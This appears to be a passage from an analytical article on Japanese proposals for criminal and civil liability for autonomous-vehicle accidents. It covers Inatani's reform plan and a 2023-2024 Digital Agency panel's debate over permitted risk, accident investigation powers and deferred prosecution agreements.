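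Information from an accident is much more useful if it reaches other makers. Inatani wants a single safety agency for AI systems, modelled partly on aviation, with staff who move between industry and government. It would investigate accidents, share the necessary findings and revise the performance standards. Under this form of agile governance, one company's accident can become a test that every company's car must pass. In January 2024 Inatani added near misses to the data that companies should share, along with some data they regard as commercially sensitive. Compensating companies could preserve their incentive to collect it.

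Japan had nothing like this at the time. In the minutes, the Digital Agency's *Study of Approaches to Social Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in the AI* (2023), Suda, the engineer on the panel, said that three government bureaus supported the existing accident committee for automated driving, but that it lacked investigative powers. Suda had been unable to hold specific hearings. Responsibility was still divided among agencies in November 2025. A chart in the transport ministry's *自動運転の普及・拡大に向けた取組みについて* (2025) shows the police agency handling traffic rules, the transport ministry handling vehicle and road safety, the Ministry of Justice studying criminal liability, and the Digital Agency coordinating strategy.

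### The white board under the new rules

Under the reform, the outcome in the case of the driverless car that mistook a pedestrian's white board for part of a sign would depend heavily on whether the company had declared the risk before the accident, according to a flowchart that Inatani drew in August 2020.

The engineer who wrote the software would have to explain it to investigators, but if the car met the standard, neither the engineer nor the quality manager should be convicted. If the manager had knowingly falsified a test, the doctrine of permitted risk would not apply, and the manufacturer could improve its position by handing over the evidence.

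If the manufacturer's risk analysis had listed people carrying large flat objects, the manufacturer compensates the family, and the criminal case ends as long as it has been open with the authorities. If it had searched properly for risks but missed this one, the public scheme ultimately pays. Experts investigate, the manufacturer negotiates improvements with the authorities, and other makers learn about the problem. The next such accident is then a known risk, so the maker must pay for it. If the manufacturer had received three reports of the same error and concealed them during certification, it faces heavy sanctions and needs a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA).

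The 2023 opinion is weakest on the honest manufacturer that missed the risk. If the manufacturer supplied a compliant car, told the truth and cooperated, none of the listed sanctions applies, so none would force it to accept expensive improvements. Inatani's 2020 scheme included strict criminal liability for companies, which would have put pressure on such a manufacturer. Without that liability, the pressure would have to come from the regulator's power over certification or from the prospect of paying for the next accident.

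The operator would usually be better off than today, because primary liability would move to the manufacturer. The operator would share that liability if it had materially affected how the car behaved, for example by running it with dirty cameras. Inatani wants to protect "developers and others" from excessive fear of prosecution, but it is unclear whether this includes the operator's remote supervisor.

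The company that supplied the camera could also face sanctions if it had contributed materially to a breach of the standard. Otherwise the main issue is how to divide the compensation. Inatani would let either the law or contracts allocate the risk, but recognises that powerful suppliers may distort the contracts. A carmaker that can buy cameras from only one supplier may have to accept its terms.

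### Can anyone tell whether a car meets the standard?

The engineer's protection depends on whether the system meets its performance standard. Inatani concedes that even experts cannot easily tell whether it does, and gives this as a reason for adding sanctions and strict liability.

Suppose the standard allows one serious accident per 10 million km. If accidents happen independently, testers need about 30 million km without a serious accident to be 95% confident that the car meets it, since e⁻³ is about 5%. Ten test cars that each drive 50,000 km a year would take 60 years. A fleet of 1,000 could do it in about seven months, but the public would already be sharing the road with those cars. Simulations and track tests are much faster, but they can't include dangers that nobody foresaw, such as the white board.

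After a fatal accident, investigators would still have to find out whether the car met the standard, so permitted risk would make a conviction less likely but would not necessarily shorten the investigation. The terms of a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) could even increase the danger for individuals, because a company facing a sanction of 1.5 billion yen has a strong reason to claim that a careless employee acted knowingly.

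### Do deferred prosecutions change companies?

Inatani reports that American corporate sanctions hardly worked until about 2003, despite severe penalties and strong investigative powers, and credits DPAs with the improvement. METI supports this with figures from the law firm Gibson Dunn. Total fines for corporate crime have varied from year to year but generally risen since 2003, and METI infers that enforcement has become more effective.

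Rising fines are weak evidence that companies behave better, because the total can also rise when companies commit more crimes, when prosecutors demand more money for the same crime, or when a few cases become very large. METI does not compare companies that received DPAs with similar companies that prosecutors took to court. Comparing their later offences, or how quickly they report defects in the case of cars, would be a better test.

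The American experience may also transfer poorly to AI accidents. Foreign bribery, where DPAs have an established record, usually involves somebody who knows about the crime and can report it. A whistleblower could also reveal a falsified test, but in the accident with the white board, perhaps nobody had noticed an error to report.

In the January 2024 opinion, Inatani cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi's criticism that even American law gives companies too little incentive to disclose safety problems and recall products voluntarily. Inatani uses this to question whether Japan's much milder rules can get companies to cooperate with accident investigations. The criticism is also a reason for caution about the proposal, since the United States already has the large fines and DPAs that Inatani wants Japan to adopt.

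As a smaller first step, Inatani suggested introducing strict sanctions for companies that obstruct accident investigations and adding deferred prosecution agreements later. Japan could try this before settling how far companies should be liable for the accidents themselves, but it would need an agency with the power to investigate.

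## How the government panel and criminal law scholars responded

The Digital Agency panel met six times between 25 December 2023 and 23 May 2024 and accepted about half of Inatani's plan. Its members included criminal, civil and administrative lawyers, engineers, a carmakers' representative and a lawyer for crime victims. They agreed that safety standards should influence liability and that an independent body should investigate accidents. But they did not promise that an engineer whose car met the standard would avoid conviction, and they disagreed about deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs).

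Permitted risk came up at the panel's first meeting and met resistance in February. The secretariat's summary of the first meeting, デジタル庁's *第2回事務局資料* (2024), includes a proposal to combine it with performance standards so that fear of personal liability would not paralyse developers.

### The Ministry of Justice and the victims' lawyer

On 27 February 2024 Tamamoto, a Ministry of Justice official, explained the law of professional negligence to the panel and raised difficulties with protecting individuals and with deferring prosecutions. According to the minutes (デジタル庁, *AI時代における自動運転車の社会的ルールの在り方検討サブワーキンググループ(第3回) 議事録*, 2024), the government had recently faced a similar question about air accidents. The prime minister had told parliament that exempting individuals from criminal liability would need careful thought, given the purposes of punishment and the feelings of victims and the public.

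Tamamoto saw little use in a guideline under which accident investigators promise not to hand their evidence to the police, because the police can seize it anyway. A statute could forbid the seizure, but then prosecutors could hardly bring a case, and punishment would serve neither retribution nor prevention. Limiting the protection to minor accidents would not help much, since it takes a full investigation to find out how serious an accident was.

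Tamamoto objected to DPAs mainly because of their timing. Prosecutors must know enough to decide whether a deal is appropriate, and must have enough evidence to go to trial if the company breaks it, so they can agree to one only when the investigation is well advanced. The company still has to go through the investigation, and the prospect of a deal gives it little extra reason to start looking for the cause the day after the crash. Prosecutors would also find it hard to check whether a carmaker was carrying out the safety measures it had promised.

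This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes DPAs will shorten investigations, but less serious for the graded penalties in Inatani's plan. If a company knows that silence raises the eventual sanction, it has a reason to report early even if the agreement comes a year later. But it must know the terms in advance, and Tamamoto also told the panel that prosecutors can hardly set uniform charging criteria apart from the facts of each case. Without published guidelines like those of American prosecutors, a Japanese company's lawyers have little to rely on when they advise it to confess.

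Japanese lawmakers had already rejected deals over a suspect's own guilt when they created the existing agreement system, after critics warned that suspects would hold out for better terms. The system came into force in 2018, and prosecutors had used it three times by the time of the meeting.

Takahashi, the victims' lawyer, opposed immunity even for slight negligence. Takahashi argued that no other technical field in Japan had it, including medicine, aviation and nuclear power, and that the public would see no reason to start with cars, which cause far more accidents. Until the end of November 2008, bereaved families had almost no rights in a criminal trial, and in high-profile cases they had to enter a draw for a seat in the public gallery. A campaign that collected 557,215 signatures helped bring about the present system, in which victims can take part in the trial. Takahashi suspected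 that taking that trial away through immunity would violate the constitutional right of access to the courts.

The constitutional point looks weak, since prosecutors may already decline to charge someone whose guilt they can prove. But victims can challenge that decision before a review commission, and a statutory immunity would probably leave them no decision to challenge.

The Mitsubishi case was one of Takahashi's main examples. The company had deliberately concealed earlier failures, but nobody meant to kill, so the courts convicted the two managers of professional negligence. A blanket immunity for negligence would have prevented those convictions. Inatani's narrower proposal, permitted risk, would protect only people whose product met the standard, and a wheel hub that had already broken at least 16 times would probably have failed it.

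### Could engineers rely on the traffic rules?

Matsunaga, whose wife and daughter died in April 2019 when an elderly driver mistook the accelerator for the brake, spoke favorably of automation on behalf of an association of bereaved families on 26 April 2024. The minutes, デジタル庁's *AI時代における自動運転車の社会的ルールの在り方検討サブワーキンググループ(第5回) 議事録* (2024), record Matsunaga's description of self-driving cars as a "star of hope" for people in the countryside who cannot manage without a car.

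The association asked that engineers learn the Road Traffic Act and program the cars to obey it. In its view, if a maker built a car that could not follow the rules and the car killed someone, the public would not accept that nobody was punished. But if the car obeyed the rules and still had an accident, the association, on its lawyer's advice, saw no criminal liability. This is close to Inatani's permitted risk, but with the Road Traffic Act in place of a performance standard.

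Takahashi developed the idea by arguing that the act collects the lessons of past accidents, so a car that follows it can cause only accidents that nobody could have foreseen, while a car that breaks it causes foreseeable ones. Takahashi added that judges tend to reason in the same order, first deciding whether the accused should have prevented the accident and then calling it foreseeable or unforeseeable to fit the verdict. This was considerable support for the complaint that foreseeability is an unreliable test, coming from a lawyer who opposed Inatani on immunity.

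The traffic rules are not very exact either. At a crossing without signals, a car must approach slowly enough to stop at the line unless clearly nobody is about to cross. Takahashi had photographed a crossing where a hedge and a low wall hid all but the front wheel of a pram, and doubted that current systems would slow down for it. At a blind junction, a driver must slow down even on the wider road, but prosecutors are lenient if that road is "clearly wider". Courts count a road as clearly wider if it is twice as wide as the other, but not if it is one and a half times as wide. Their rulings differ for ratios in between, such as the 1.6 (24 to 15) that Takahashi measured at one junction.

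A deeper problem is deciding whether the car complied with the law. Suppose the accident involving the pedestrian with the white board happens on a marked crossing. The engineers programmed the car to give way there, and it almost always does, but this time it mistook the board for part of a sign and drove on. The car obeys the law if we judge it over a million crossings, but not if we judge it on this one, so the answer again depends on whether we choose a general or a specific description. A performance standard avoids the problem only if it sets an acceptable rate of failure. The families accepted that accidents would never disappear completely, but they did not say how often a car could be allowed to break the rules.

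Imai did not accept compliance with any set of rules as a complete defence. Imai considered a breach of the Road Traffic Act only indirect evidence of negligence, and called it a plain misunderstanding to say that a maker who follows international technical standards (ISO) cannot be negligent. Imai would look at what the designers knew and what they spent on prevention. If they took the known risks into account and paid for suitable precautions, a higher accident rate years later does not by itself make the harm foreseeable. But if traffic violations become common in the area where the car operates, and the maker can know this, somebody has to revise the software, and a person who fails to do so may be guilty of negligence by omission.

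This approach keeps the law of negligence and deals sensibly with updates. It reassures the quality manager less than a safety certificate would, because a court would still decide afterwards whether the precautions were sufficient.

Another criminal law scholar, Takaaki Matsumiya, takes a position closer to Inatani's here in *Automated Driving and Criminal Law*. Matsumiya defines permitted risk as the level of unavoidable accidents that society will tolerate without holding anybody responsible, and says makers must reach that level before the cars go into use. Matsumiya also wants scholars to examine accident inquiries as a way of avoiding criminal liability, and argues that an AI could be criminally liable only if the law made it the equal of human beings. The article's abstract does not mention Inatani, and the concept of permitted risk was widely used among criminal lawyers long before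 either scholar applied it to cars.

### Investigators without powers

Suda, the engineer, had chaired the inquiry into the August 2021 bus collision in the athletes' village. At the second meeting, on 30 January 2024, Suda described the difficulty of investigating without legal powers. The victim and a traffic guide declined to be interviewed, and some of the driving data had been lost, so the inquiry relied partly on inference. It found that a combination of causes had led to the collision, including poor safety planning and mistakes by the onboard operator and the guide. The minutes are in デジタル庁's *AI時代における自動運転車の社会的ルールの在り方検討サブワーキンググループ(第2回) 議事録* (2024).

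Suda wanted a body like the Japan Transport Safety Board, which investigates rail, air and sea accidents under its own statute. In Suda's view, the new body should look for causes and leave blame to the police. Nakahara, a civil lawyer, pointed out that a published report will raise questions of liability whatever its purpose. Suda agreed, and hoped for some form of immunity in the long run.

Takahashi also wanted stronger investigators, but mainly to get at the truth. After a ski bus crashed at Karuizawa, a committee relied largely on interviews, while the police closed the road and ran tests. The police found that the driver had not mastered a gearbox that slips into neutral if the driver changes down too quickly. But police and prosecutors also make mistakes. In February Takahashi described a case in which a child died after a chopstick pierced the throat and reached the brain. Prosecutors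 accused a doctor of missing a treatable blood clot. The clot weighed only 26 grams, however, while the brain weighed 1,510 grams, against an average of 1,240 for a child. To Takahashi this pointed to a blocked vein that surgeons could hardly have treated. Takahashi therefore wanted courts to respect an expert body's findings on how an accident happened, though the constitution would not allow those findings to be binding.

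At the last meeting, on 23 May 2024, the members still disagreed about how much compulsory power an accident investigation body needs (デジタル庁's *AI時代における自動運転車の社会的ルールの在り方検討サブワーキンググループ(第6回) 議事録* (2024)). Imai, who sat on the committee for accidents with commercial vehicles, said that it learned a good deal without such powers. The chair, Kozuka, sat on a consumer safety commission that had them but had not used them once in ten years. Imai compared compulsory powers to a sword that stays in its sheath. The commission's experience may mean that the powers are unnecessary, or that companies cooperate because the powers exist.

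Sakamaki, a scholar of criminal procedure, thought the conflict between accident inquiries and criminal investigations was an old one and would continue. Both need the same facts about how the accident happened, and Sakamaki was pleased that the draft report made coordination between them a short-term task. The draft also made approval of automated systems conditional on their makers cooperating after serious accidents.

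Even with that obligation, an engineer has a reason to keep quiet. Tamamoto had explained that courts normally exclude statements made to accident investigators, but the police can still seize documents and question the engineer separately.

### Fines for carmakers, and deals with them

Takahashi and Inatani agreed more about companies than about engineers. At the January meeting, Takahashi complained that Japanese companies pay fines of only one or two million yen, and suggested tens or hundreds of billions. Takahashi could also imagine leniency for a developer who gave evidence against a superior, if the courts then punished both the superior and the company. Ochiai, a lawyer on the panel, said the two proposals were broadly similar. However, Takahashi would bargain with the employee in order to prosecute the company, whereas Inatani would bargain with the company, which might then hand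 over the employee.

By April, Inatani was arguing mainly from the behaviour of foreign technology companies. Hatano, from the carmakers' association, pointed out that automated cars have had to carry data recorders since 2020, which makes defects easier to prove than in most other products. Hatano argued that if proof was a general problem, the government should look at all products rather than single out self-driving cars. Inatani replied that Volkswagen had shown how well software can hide cheating, and that AI could hide it better.

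The recorders are mainly useful for reconstructing a particular accident. At the same meeting, Kuki, an engineer at Honda, said the company's Level 3 car logs when the system switches on and off and when it asks the driver to take over. It also stores speed changes and video, which the law does not require. None of this data would show whether the company had three earlier reports on file of people being mistaken for signs.

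Ochiai thought a duty to cooperate would probably be enough for Japanese makers, but that foreign technology companies might ignore a fine of a few hundred thousand or a few million yen. Ochiai believed one of them had already failed to pay such a penalty under telecommunications law. Ochiai therefore wanted the panel to discuss Inatani's sanctions directly. Kozuka thought the sanctions might be an issue for the medium or long term.

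Direct disagreement over DPAs came in May, when Yoshikai, the former prosecutor, warned that American prosecutors bring cases they have little chance of winning and then settle them by bargaining, which Japanese prosecutors do not do. Critics also doubted that DPAs prevented corporate crime, because some companies had broken the law again after signing an agreement and setting up a compliance programme.

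Inatani answered that the authorities catch far more offences with DPAs, and that a company which breaks its agreement faces sanctions. Inatani argued that DPAs should be compared with a system that lacks them, not with perfect compliance. Inatani also questioned whether Japan's own practice was a good model, and named several controversial prosecutions, including that of the programmer of the file-sharing software Winny, whom the courts eventually acquitted.

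The two were using different measures. The number of offences that come to light helps show whether companies have stopped hiding evidence, while repeat offending helps show whether they have reformed. DPAs could easily bring more offences to light without reducing repeat offending. Disclosure matters more for accident investigation, but Inatani's plan is meant to achieve both disclosure and reform.

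### What the panel kept and what it postponed

The table compares Inatani's plan with the outcome, based on the Digital Agency's minutes of the last meeting and the goals in its August 2024 slides.

| Inatani's proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Specific safety standards, updated after accidents and near misses | Accepted |
| No conviction of individuals if the car met the standard | Weakened: authorities and courts should take compliance into account |
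| Independent accident investigation | Accepted, with legal powers, but no agreement in May on how much compulsion |
| Heavy company sanctions, with DPAs | No agreement on DPAs; sanctions left as a possible longer-term issue |
| Strict compensation liability for makers | Not adopted; present liability rules continue for the time being |

The second row matters most to engineers. The draft report said that if a car performed as the standards require, one could in principle regard an accident as impossible to foresee or avoid. Takahashi wanted it to be clear that there could be exceptions, and the secretariat had no objection. Meeting the standards therefore gives a quality manager a better argument in court but does not guarantee that it will succeed. Sato still called the result a big step forward, because until then developers had heard only that everything depended on the case. Inatani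 described it as a delicate balance and asked the panel not to disturb it.

An earlier draft had said that carelessness by remote supervisors was unlikely to be the direct cause of an accident. That sentence was later removed. Sato asked for it to be restored, but Imai objected that this depends on what the supervisor can actually do. In a note for the first meeting, *AI時代における自動運転車の社会的ルールの在り方SWG 第1回* (今井, 2024), Imai had left open whether a court might treat a supervisor as the driver. If it did, the supervisor would face the heavier offence of negligent driving.

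The present system of compensation better served victims' interests. Goto, a civil lawyer, told the fourth meeting that 99.6% of voluntary car insurance policies with injury cover set no limit on that cover, whereas a public fund would probably cap its payments (デジタル庁, *AI時代における自動運転車の社会的ルールの在り方検討サブワーキンググループ(第4回) 議事録*, 2024). Inatani replied that with effective accident investigation, it would matter less whether victims claimed directly from the maker or insurers paid first and recovered the money later, but he still preferred to move towards strict liability for makers. The draft report called for the government to complete its review of vehicle liability in 2025.

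Harada, an administrative lawyer, went further in April and proposed a compensation scheme instead of a search for the individual culprit. Users, makers and the state would pay into the scheme, and accident findings would change their shares in the following year. Harada shared much of Inatani's diagnosis and feared that searching for a culprit would put all the blame on whoever happened to be closest to the accident. Harada admitted, however, that the scheme was unlikely to become law.

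Inatani allowed two to three years for most of the reforms, a period that ends in December 2026. The criminal law reforms were still at an early stage in 2025, when the Ministry of Justice was studying liability and METI's study group was discussing what a Japanese deferred prosecution agreement would require. The 2026 amendment to the act on driving offences did not reduce engineers' criminal liability.
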